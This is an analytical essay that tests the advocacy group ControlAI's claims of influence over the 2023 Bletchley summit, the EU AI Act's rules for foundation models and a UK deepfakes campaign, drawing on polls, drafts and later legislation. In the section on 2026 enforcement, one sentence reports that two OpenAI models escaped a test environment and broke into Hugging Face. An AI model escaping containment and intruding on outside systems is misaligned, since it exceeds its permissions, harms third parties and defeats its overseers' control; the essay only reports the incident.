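ControlAI claims to have made AI a front-page topic among British journalists. It got a lot of coverage for a new group, but reporters were already interested. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) appeared on 19 October, the day before the first article on ControlAI's list.

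### The October poll

ControlAI also commissioned a poll from YouGov. YouGov questioned 2,086 UK adults online on 18 and 19 October and weighted the answers to represent the adult population, according to ControlAI's *Poll Results*. The main findings come from ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), which paraphrases most of the questions.

| Proposal, in ControlAI's paraphrase | Support | Oppose |
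|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
| Hold technology companies liable for harms | 79% | not given |
| Set up a global watchdog for AI | 78% | 8% |
| Make it a goal to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | not given |
| Require companies to register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Ban "smarter-than-human" AI by international treaty | 60% | not given |
| Prevent AI from acquiring superhuman abilities at all | 60% | not given |
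| Slow the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

The paraphrasing matters because small differences in wording can change poll results a lot. More people supported banning smarter-than-human AI than supported slowing AI down, even though a ban would also slow it down. Respondents backed every regulation in the poll, including the registration of training runs, which few can have thought about before. People tend to agree with proposals in surveys, and none of the results ControlAI reported came from a question that mentioned the drawbacks of a ban.

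Other polling also suggests that the public was wary of AI. Deltapoll interviewed 1,090 UK adults for the government on 9–13 October, and the largest group thought AI had more risks than benefits (UK government, 2023). In the same survey, 76 per cent wanted independent experts to test powerful AI. This does not confirm the 60 per cent figure, because someone can want testing and still oppose a ban.

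The poll included questions on deepfakes and superintelligence, the subjects of two later ControlAI campaigns. A ban on deepfakes was the most popular proposal in the poll, and ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes first.

### Did ministers stop endorsing scaling policies?

ControlAI says that it "reversed" an endorsement of scaling policies, and that even Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, refused to use the term when asked directly. The government's publications show no reversal. On 27 October, a week into the press campaign, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists responsible capability scaling first among nine practices. The paper describes risk thresholds, protections agreed in advance, and preparations to pause if those protections are missing, which is in substance what ARC Evals had proposed.

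The paper also says that it is not government policy and that it recommends no particular combination of practices. ControlAI could fairly argue that this is less than an endorsement, but ministers promoted the idea. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, put responsible capability scaling first in its account of the paper. Donelan then chaired a session on the subject at the summit. A week later she told the Commons that she had "been advocating for responsible capability scaling", which she compared to a smoke alarm, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

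ControlAI does not say when or where Sunak refused, or who had asked him. He did not use the phrase in his speech before the summit or in his closing statement, which is consistent with ControlAI's story but could just as easily mean that he disliked jargon. The campaign also cannot take credit for the government's slightly different name for the policies, because Anthropic was already using that name on 5 October.

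### What the joint statement left out

ControlAI's second claim, that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling or scaling policies, is correct. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions neither, but it encourages developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" dangerous capabilities, and a scaling policy is one such plan.

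Crediting ControlAI with the omission would require an earlier draft that endorsed scaling policies, and ControlAI cites none. A simpler explanation is that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union had to accept the text, and they had little reason to name a policy that an American non-profit had proposed and an American company had adopted only weeks before.

The wording on the danger that mattered most to ControlAI seems to have become weaker during the campaign. The National reported that the leaked draft said AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". The final text refers only to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase about catastrophic harm remained, but it was already in the draft of 16 October, before ControlAI's press campaign.

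Whatever kept scaling policies out of the Declaration, sixteen companies committed to them in all but name at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those thresholds. Scaling policies now had the international backing that ControlAI had campaigned to prevent.

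### Sunak and extinction

The third claim is that Sunak gave a speech recognising AI as a "major extinction risk". In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in full and said that leaders had a responsibility to act on such warnings. But he placed the loss of human control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He took the possibility seriously, but "major" overstates how likely he thought it was.

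Sunak came close to ControlAI's complaint about scaling policies when he said in the speech the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". His remedy was a government institute to test models, and he refused to "rush to regulate". A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he mentioned losing control of AI but not extinction.

He was also interested in the subject before the campaign began. In May 2023, five months before ControlAI existed, his office reported that he had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

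### Separating one group's influence from everyone else's

Other groups also campaigned around the summit, so even an accurate claim about its result would leave open who had brought it about. PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park for an indefinite pause. Another group put up billboards in London asking for a pause on scaling, and acknowledged in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) that ControlAI's campaign was bigger. The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023) announced advertisements aimed at delegates' devices, accusing Sunak of letting technology platforms set the agenda.

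Other people had better access than any of these groups. Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, were on the expert panel that reviewed the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Ian Hogarth, whose venture capital firm had invested in Conjecture, chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Miotti's policy paper from the same weeks, *Taking control* (2023), cites Hogarth's view that stopping the race to "godlike AI" was a crucial priority. Ministers could therefore have heard much of ControlAI's argument from Hogarth, their own adviser. The connection could also have given ControlAI's circle some private influence that public documents would not show.

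Dated drafts would be the best evidence of influence, especially if a passage changed soon after a group objected to it. Dates can also rule out a claim of influence, as they do for the reference to catastrophic harm. Influence is also easier to trace when few people make the same demand. Many people wanted Sunak to talk about extinction, so the fact that he did does not show which of them influenced him, but far fewer were campaigning against scaling policies by name.

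Wording in the summit's documents that matches ControlAI's position may have come from elsewhere. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the roundtables, says that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". ControlAI would agree, but ARC Evals and Christiano had said the same while promoting those policies. The summary also says that a pause in some aspects of frontier development might be suitable. This was closer to what ControlAI wanted than anything on its list of achievements, but PauseAI and others had also asked for a pause.

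Officials who negotiated the text could say whether it ever contained an endorsement and, if so, why they removed it. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, would be an obvious person to ask. He appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry on 8 November. A campaign can make its claims easier to check by writing down beforehand what officials are saying and what it expects them to do without pressure.

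On 26 October ARC Evals, now METR, edited its page on scaling policies to make clearer that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. This is the best-documented change in the dispute, though ControlAI does not claim credit for it. A footnote dates the edit and explains that readers had worried that the page gave that impression. Leahy and Alfour had published their attack two days earlier, but METR does not name the readers, and other critics were raising similar objections.

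## Influencing a law near completion: foundation models in the EU AI Act

Within weeks of the Bletchley summit, ControlAI turned to the AI Act, a law the European Union had been working on since April 2021. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to exempt foundation models from its binding rules. ControlAI, which was then asking for binding regulation rather than a ban, campaigned against the exemption until negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

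### Closed talks in Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide what they want to change. Their negotiators then work out one text in private meetings called trilogues, with the Commission as mediator. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

An outside group has few chances to influence a law near completion, because negotiators mostly choose between wordings their own side has already approved, and drafts circulate privately. Companies with good contacts hear of changes early. According to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft had a paper dated 13 October responding to a shift in the talks that did not become public until 17 October. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its suggested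 wording beside the three institutions' versions. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, including 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

ControlAI was worse placed than most campaigners because it was new and British. Britain had left the EU, so the group had no government of its own in the Council and no local members of the European Parliament to approach. It could still try to make an exemption embarrassing for the governments that wanted one.

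### How the dispute unfolded

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its use. This works for a product like a toaster, whose maker knows what it is for, but it fails for a model with countless possible uses, as *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains. In May 2022 France, which was then chairing the Council, proposed that the law cover such models whatever their use, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

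ChatGPT's release that November made the question urgent. In June 2023 Parliament voted for rules that would require developers of every foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, and to test and document their models. Several governments thought this too broad, so in October the negotiators considered tiers, with light duties for most models and outside audits for the most capable. The Future Society, a policy research group, estimated that about ten companies would fall into the top tier.

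The plan collapsed on 9 November. At a Council working group meeting, officials objected to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an informal document that commits nobody, proposing "mandatory self-regulation" as an alternative. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would follow a code of conduct, publish data sheets on their models and face sanctions only after repeated breaches. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that companies could choose whether to sign the code, which would be mandatory only for those that did.

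The Commission offered a compromise the next day, but the negotiators had still not agreed after a meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. They had little time left because the European elections in June 2024 threatened to delay the whole law.

| Version | Most foundation models | The most powerful models |
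|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties on risk, testing and documentation | The same duties |
| Tiers, October 2023 | Light binding duties | Outside audits and a plan to reduce risks |
| France, Germany and Italy, 18 November | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first | The same code |
| Commission, 19 November | Light duties | Documentation, monitoring and a non-binding code |
| Final Act | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

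### The case for regulating uses and the case for regulating models

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, a French AI start-up founded that spring, compared a model to the programming language C in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. People can write malware in C, and the law bans the malware rather than the language. On this view, harm depends on how a model is used, and the company that turns a model into a recruitment tool knows far more about the risks to job applicants than the model's developer.

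The three governments also had an economic argument. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, warned that the biggest companies could comply with rules that smaller ones, such as the German start-up Aleph Alpha, might struggle to meet. A law meant to restrain large American companies would then have protected them from European competitors. Even *A law for foundation models*, which favours regulation, concedes that duties on every developer would strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. European industry associations were worried about the region's weak position, as only 8 per cent of European companies used AI in their daily operations, according to the joint statement quoted in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*.

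The opposing case starts with a flaw in the comparison with C, which is that a model may supply instructions for writing malware and a programming language doesn't. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* adds that a fault in a model spreads to every product built on it, and that their makers often cannot find or fix it. A company selling a recruitment tool can test the tool for bias, but it can't change the training data of a model it rents from OpenAI. Companies can also withdraw from codes of conduct, as X, formerly Twitter, had done with the EU's code on disinformation.

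The economic argument was strong against Parliament's June text but much weaker against the tiers, which would have spared small developers the strictest duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have faced those duties only after training a model as powerful as the leading models, and a company that can pay for that can probably pay for safety tests. The industry associations made a better objection in their letter, which DIGITALEUROPE (2023) published on 23 November. They argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact".

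Both start-ups had unusually good access to their governments. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital minister, advised Mistral and owned part of it. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). This access may explain why the governments took up the companies' argument, but it doesn't show that the argument was wrong.

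### What ControlAI did

ControlAI argued that an exemption for foundation models would be dangerous because it would leave the most powerful AI unregulated. It also argued that the exemption would burden small businesses by making those that build on the models "entirely liable" for any harm the models caused. "Entirely" overstated the point, because the Act mainly sets safety duties and fines, while other laws deal with compensation. But the complaint was sound, since these firms would have had to answer to regulators for faults they could not see.

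The small-business argument was well chosen because it addressed the three governments' own concern, European competitiveness, and a minister could accept it without believing that AI might kill everyone. ControlAI was not the first to make it. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, had already asked for a fairer division of duties.

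The group's most substantial piece of work was another YouGov poll. Between 21 and 28 November YouGov questioned 4,393 adults online: 1,136 in Germany, 1,110 in Spain, 1,095 in France and 1,052 in Italy. It weighted each sample to represent the country's adults. The choice of countries was shrewd because it covered the three whose governments were resisting the rules, as well as Spain, which was chairing the Council and negotiating on its behalf.

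The results come from ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), which paraphrases the questions:

- More than 80 per cent in every country wanted the Act to hold model makers wholly or partly responsible for harm from their models.
- More than two thirds wanted developers of foundation models to have to prove that the models were safe.
- At least 63 per cent wanted companies to register training runs for powerful models.
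- No more than 6 per cent thought that only the distributors of AI models should be legally responsible.

The first result does not show that respondents rejected the non-paper, because it combines people who wanted model makers to bear all the responsibility with people who wanted them to bear some. Someone could hold a developer partly responsible for harm and still prefer a code of conduct to detailed rules. The second result concerns a stricter requirement than any the negotiators were discussing, since even Parliament had not asked developers to prove their models safe. The poll does show that few people wanted the makers of foundation models to escape responsibility altogether.

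The poll got some press coverage. In *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, Davies reported it for Euronews alongside an experts' letter, though she gave the sample as 1,000, roughly the number in each country. She also cited ControlAI as the source of a quotation from an anonymous Parliament official who called the three governments' move a "declaration of war". The official had said this to Euractiv (2023) at least a week earlier, so ControlAI was probably repeating published reporting.

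In its account of the campaign, ControlAI lists no partners and no open letter of its own. The experts' letter in Davies's article, dated 26 November and addressed to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy, came from Atomium, a European science and media organisation. Another group of experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

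### What the Act requires

Negotiators reached their deal after 36 hours of talks. The deal included "additional binding obligations" for foundation models, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU’s tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). The negotiators had agreed only on principles, and officials still had to write much of the text, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* (2023).

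Under the finished Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

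The Act addresses the industry's complaint about measurement by setting a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk if it considers the model just as capable, and it can change the threshold as technology develops.

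The usual estimate of training compute is six times the parameters times the training tokens, or word fragments. The six is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

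That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the stricter duties would apply. With the same training data, a model would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. One with 7 billion parameters would use about 6.3 × 10^23 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory thought GPT-4 was the only model above it.

Crossing the threshold brings extra duties but does not make a model illegal, whereas the global cap on training compute that some campaigners wanted would ban any model above it. Under the Act, a company that tests its model and manages the risks may train a bigger one.

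### Did ControlAI defeat the exemption?

ControlAI claims to have "defeated" the exemption. If "exemption" means the three governments' plan to replace legal duties with a code of conduct, it did fail. The final rules for the most powerful models were stricter than the Commission's compromise of 19 November, which would have added only a non-binding code. The negotiators therefore moved towards ControlAI's position during the weeks of its campaign.

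Corporate Europe Observatory reports that most of the duties Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, were deleted, and it judges that France, Germany and Italy largely succeeded. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, said it was fine. Corporate Europe Observatory's judgment is close to right for most models, but too gloomy about the most powerful ones, for which the three governments had wanted no binding rules at all.

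Parliament's negotiators have the best claim to the credit, because they could refuse to approve the law. They had also made up their minds before YouGov began polling on 21 November. A week earlier Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, had told TIME that the Council's position was "an absolute no go". *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), published in Fortune, reported that Axel Voss, a German conservative, also rejected the non-paper. In March Voss had resisted classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. With Voss against the non-paper, the three governments could not count on the centre-right to accept an exemption.

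Other campaigners had been at work for longer. Researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere had published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, with 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The Future of Life Institute had more than twenty staff across the United States and Europe, and its president, Max Tegmark, was arguing publicly with Cédric O. Amnesty International also criticised the three governments. In a German press interview (Visser 2023, *AI Act*), Daniel Privitera, who ran a German AI risk centre called KIRA, argued for strict rules on only the strongest models. The negotiators agreed to something close to this two weeks later.

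TIME and Fortune covered the dispute in detail that November without mentioning ControlAI. ControlAI's claim to have defeated the exemption is weak by the standard applied to the Bletchley claims. It supported the winning side, and its poll may have given Parliament's negotiators a useful figure to quote, but the exemption would very probably have failed without ControlAI. Its more modest claim that it drew media and public attention to the exemption is fair, although Euractiv had reported the threat to the law by 10 November.

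### The rules in 2026

ControlAI's campaign ended with the December deal, but lobbying over the Act continued. The Act left many details to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that in March 2025 politicians who had helped write the Act feared the EU would water down its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. A group that wanted to protect its 2023 gains would have needed people in Brussels for years, and by March 2025 ControlAI was launching the Direct Institutional Plan.

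The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to fix problems and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

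Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control, ControlAI's main concern. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The Commission can enforce the rules for models before these postponed rules, even though France, Germany and Italy had wanted the law to cover uses rather than models.

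The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the Commission's AI Office to use its powers more actively.

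## Building a coalition on a present harm: the deepfakes campaign, 2023–2024

ControlAI began its next campaign in December 2023, the month negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act. It wanted a ban on deepfakes, which had been the most popular proposal in its October poll, and it wanted every company that helped produce one to be legally liable. The campaign ran until June 2024 and gave ControlAI a long list of named supporters in Parliament. It also led other people in AI safety to question the honesty of ControlAI's leaders, because the leaders feared human extinction more than deepfakes.

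### Why start with deepfakes

Leahy explained the choice in a January 2024 interview with TIME, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, shortly before he joined a panel on deepfakes at a fringe event in Davos. He gave a political reason and a structural one. The political reason was that almost everyone agrees deepfakes are bad, so a ban is "a very politically popular position" and an easy place for governments to begin. ControlAI reported that support for a ban was 77 per cent in France, 74 per cent in Italy and 82 per cent in Spain.

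ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes partly because Leahy saw deepfakes and AGI as two cases of one problem. He argued that in both cases the law must apply to the people who build, distribute and host the technology, as well as those who misuse it. Societies already do this with child sexual abuse material. If politicians could do the same for deepfakes, they might have a chance of doing it for AGI.

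In the same interview, he called for an international cap on training compute, said that both the cap and the deepfake proposal were only first steps, and doubted that humanity had ten years left to act.

The analogy holds only in part. Liability works by making developers pay for harm, or fear having to. Leahy pointed out that a government needn't catch every offender for this to change what developers do. But nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, which may be why he proposed a cap for AGI instead of liability. A teenager can run face-swapping software on a home computer, but only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, which Leahy thought made a cap enforceable. The idea that the law should bind developers before anyone misuses their product applies to both technologies, and ControlAI built its policy on it.

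### Liability along the supply chain

Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, made the full case for ControlAI that February. They described a supply chain that starts with a few companies and ends with billions of people who could each make a deepfake in under a minute. Police can't watch billions of people, so Miotti and Wasil wanted duties at each earlier link as well:

- **Model developers**, who train the AI, would have to stop it from producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, show that users could not easily get round the protections, and guarantee that the training data contained nothing illegal.
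- **Model providers**, such as app makers and websites that offer models, would have to monitor their users, detect attempts to make deepfakes and cut off the people responsible.
- **Compute providers**, who rent out the computers that models run on, would have similar duties.
- **Creators and distributors** would commit a crime, and their victims could sue them.

They drew on rules in other industries. Makers of GPS chips must ensure that the chips stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them to guide weapons. Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions.

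The companies would be liable for negligence, so one that had taken reasonable steps would not have to pay just because a user got around its safeguards. But Miotti and Wasil also wrote that companies "must show" they had taken those steps, which would reverse the usual rule that the person suing has to prove negligence. Leahy proposed a harsher rule to TIME, saying that anyone who builds a system that can produce deepfakes should be liable for the harm they cause. Unlike the paper's proposal, this might make a developer liable even if it had taken every reasonable step.

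ControlAI drafted a bill for each country. The paper doesn't print the bills but offers them on request, so its recommendations are the best guide to what they required. The Online Safety Act 2023 already made social media companies in Britain deal with illegal content, and the British bill would have extended that approach to companies that develop and supply AI models. ControlAI also offered MPs what it considered a faster route, a short amendment they could attach to a bill already before Parliament.

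The American bill would have joined several others in Congress. One was meant to punish people who shared intimate deepfakes, and another to punish people who made malicious deepfakes without labelling them. Miotti and Wasil preferred the NO FAKES Act and the NO AI FRAUD Act because they also covered companies. Even bills that covered companies could be weak. In *Recommended Amendments to Legislative Proposals on Deepfakes*, the Future of Life Institute objected to a penalty for publishing a cloning service that started at $50,000 and seemed to apply only once, however many deepfakes people made with the service. A profitable service could treat that as a business expense.

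ControlAI called its drafts "shovel-ready", but its list of achievements names no lawmaker who introduced either.

### A fake nude, from the model to the group chat

In October 2023 more than thirty girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. The state had no law against making or sharing such images, and a state senator thought it would amount to a harassment claim. Miotti and Wasil use the case to show what their law would change. They don't say what software the boys used, but one boy could, for example, have uploaded a classmate's photo to a "nudify" app that ran a freely available image model on rented servers, then posted the result in a group chat.

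The boy would commit a crime by making the image, even if he never shared it. Anyone who passed it on would commit one too, and the girl could sue them all.

The app maker would have to show that it had checked who its users were and blocked requests to undress real people. An app made for undressing people would probably have to close to comply.

The company renting out the servers would have to look for customers like this and cut them off. Miotti and Wasil cite Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which lost computing services after outsiders found child sexual abuse material connected with it. They stress that Amazon, whose servers Civitai used, had no legal duty to look. They place the material in a Civitai dataset, but the article they cite is about AI-generated images and how another supplier, OctoML, ended its partnership with the site.

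The model's developer would have to show that it had trained the model to refuse such requests or removed the ability, and that the app maker could not easily have undone this. It would also be responsible for the training data. Researchers at Stanford had found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of images used to train many models, including the popular Stable Diffusion. The organisation that published the collection withdrew it, but no law had required anyone to check the images beforehand.

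The scheme stops working if the boy downloads the model and runs it at home, where no provider can see what he is doing. Miotti and Wasil acknowledged that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it, and they wanted providers to offer models only through online services (APIs) that could cut users off. They also predicted that under their law malicious users "would only be able to access deepfake technology through APIs", but people who already had copies on their computers in 2024 could have kept using them.

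For new models, the requirement would have largely ended the free release of good image generators, because developers can't be sure what people will do with a model they run on their own computers. Many people, including artists and researchers who have never made a deepfake, would consider that a serious loss. The paper answers objections about free speech, watermarks and existing laws, but it doesn't address this one.

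The case for imposing duties on providers is stronger for a scam from January 2024. Fraudsters spent more than $15,000 promoting over 100 deepfake advertisements on Facebook, in which Rishi Sunak appeared to endorse an investment scheme. The advertisements may have reached 400,000 people. The same group had run another deepfake scam a few months earlier, so a provider with a duty to act could have cut the group off before the January scam.

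### What would have stayed legal

ControlAI's definition of a deepfake covered only fakes made without consent that "a reasonable person would mistake as real". The group said in its policy summary of 31 January 2024, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, that this definition excluded satire, memes and parody. It added on its campaign website that actors could still license their likenesses.

The definition does not fully provide those exemptions. A convincing spoof of a politician could fool a reasonable person, at least briefly, and would then count as a deepfake. Miotti and Wasil seem to have recognised the problem, because for the United States they suggested explicit exceptions modelled on copyright and defamation law. American courts protect parody, and a public official suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was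 true. A court applying similar rules to deepfakes would consider why someone had made the video as well as how real it looked.

The definition also leaves out much of what ControlAI wanted to ban. It doesn't cover a pornographic video that opens with a notice that AI made it, because no reasonable viewer would mistake the video for real. Miotti and Wasil themselves argue that such videos still humiliate the women in them, and give this as a reason not to rely on watermarks, hidden signals that mark a file as AI-made. The statement that ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign avoids the problem by defining deepfakes by their purpose: to produce sexual imagery, commit fraud or undermine democracy. That wording is better for victims of labelled pornography, but it makes the exemption for political satire depend on who decides what undermines democracy.

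They also argued that robust watermarks are impossible. But the paper quotes the Harvard researchers it cites as saying only that watermarks would "likely not be able to resist attacks from a determined adversary". Most teenagers making fake nudes are not determined adversaries in that sense.

### Where the statistics came from

The campaign repeatedly cited increases of more than 400 per cent in sexual deepfakes and 3,000 per cent in deepfake fraud between 2022 and 2023. Miotti and Wasil took the first figure from Home Security Heroes, a consumer website about home security and identity theft, and the second from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks.

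Home Security Heroes counted pornographic deepfake videos online, and the number of victims or viewers could have grown faster or slower. Onfido counted attempts to pass identity checks with a faked face. Many of those attempts failed, and the figure excludes the money victims lost and phone scams in which a caller imitates a relative's voice, so it is much narrower than ControlAI's phrase "deepfake fraud" suggests.

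Neither percentage shows how common the problem was to begin with, and a very rare kind of fraud can grow 31-fold and still be rare. The sources also had something to gain from alarming people. Miotti and Wasil's claim that more than a third of businesses had experienced deepfake fraud comes from Regula, another identity-checking company.

Deepfakes were clearly causing harm. *Deepfake Defences*, a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, cites pornographic fakes of Taylor Swift, faked audio of the London mayor Sadiq Khan, and a fraud in Hong Kong that used a fake chief financial officer. ControlAI could have made its case from incidents like these without the percentages.

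ControlAI also exaggerated the gap in the law. In its January summary, it told readers that no laws effectively targeted deepfakes and that the requirements on creators were "negligible". But the Online Safety Act, passed in October 2023, had made sharing an intimate deepfake a crime in Britain. Miotti and Wasil called the Act's duties on social media companies "an excellent step in the right direction". ControlAI was right that the Act did nothing about the companies whose models produced the images.

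### The lawmakers who signed

In *Campaign against Deepfakes*, ControlAI claims the support of 64 UK legislators. Its campaign site names 63 of them: 41 MPs, 11 members of the House of Lords, and 11 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The claim is therefore sound, though 41 is a small share of the 650 MPs.

John McDonnell and Richard Burgon, from the left of the Labour Party, signed the same statement as Danny Kruger and Miriam Cates, from the right of the Conservatives. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chaired the Commons committee on culture and media, signed too. Few other requests to regulate technology companies would have brought these people together, which supports Leahy's point about popularity. For the same reason, we can infer little from their signatures about their views on AI in general. The statement commits them to supporting legal liability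 for those who "produce deepfake technology", but a busy MP could easily have signed it as a declaration against fake pornography.

ControlAI also reports that a motion in the Scottish Parliament supported the group by name, but it does not give the motion's date, its wording or the member who proposed it. Such motions let members express a view and gather signatures, but they do not change the law. Three members of that parliament were already on ControlAI's list, so any of them might have proposed it.

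### Who led the coalition

The wider coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, brought in groups with no particular interest in human extinction. They included the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now and the children's charity Plan International. Actors were worried about losing control of their faces and voices, and women's groups were worried about sexual abuse. These organisations could speak for people harmed by deepfakes, which ControlAI, as a young British group worried about superintelligence, could not.

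ControlAI says it "spearheaded" this coalition. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says "we launched" the coalition in February 2024 and lists ControlAI among the supporters.

ControlAI probably supplied much of the policy. Its summary of 31 January predates the launch, and the institute's page repeats the sentence with the two growth figures almost word for word. Both organisations also use the same sentence about banning deepfakes "at every stage of production and distribution".

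The institute appears to have done more than ControlAI to run the coalition, at least in the United States. It analysed the bills in Congress and proposed amendments. The Future of Life Institute (2024) was still promoting the coalition in October, four months after ControlAI had ended its own campaign. It offered interviews with Max Tegmark and the presidents of the National Organization for Women and the student movement Encode Justice, but with nobody from ControlAI. "Spearheaded" therefore overstates ControlAI's role, although "supporter" may understate it, since ControlAI seems to have written the central demand.

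An open letter from the same month is easy to confuse with ControlAI's January summary because both are titled *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, put the letter together, according to Claims Journal (2024), and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported more than 850 signatories by 23 February. The shared title suggests that Critch and ControlAI were in contact, but signing the letter was not an endorsement of ControlAI's policy. The letter called for governments to criminalise deepfake child pornography, punish people who make or spread harmful deepfakes, and require developers to prevent misuse. Bloomberg Government's summary of the letter doesn't mention a duty on companies that rent out computing power, one of the more contentious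 parts of ControlAI's plan.

### What British law now prohibits

Parliament later made it a crime in England and Wales to create or commission a sexual deepfake without consent. The offence, part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 6 February 2026. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the creator meant to cause distress. According to BABL AI's *UK Government Introduces Crackdown on ‘Deepfakes’ Creation*, creators face unlimited fines, and people who share intimate deepfakes face up to two years in prison.

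The government then moved to make supplying "nudification" tools an offence through its Crime and Policing Bill. The bill completed its third reading on 25 March 2026. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, wrote in its reference page *Deepfake laws around the world* that it expected the bill to become law later that year. *Algorithm To Advantage*, a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a proposed amendment that would require technology companies to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report and block attempts to post it again.

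| Link in the chain | What ControlAI wanted | British measures on sexual deepfakes, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Criminal and civil liability | A crime to create or commission one |
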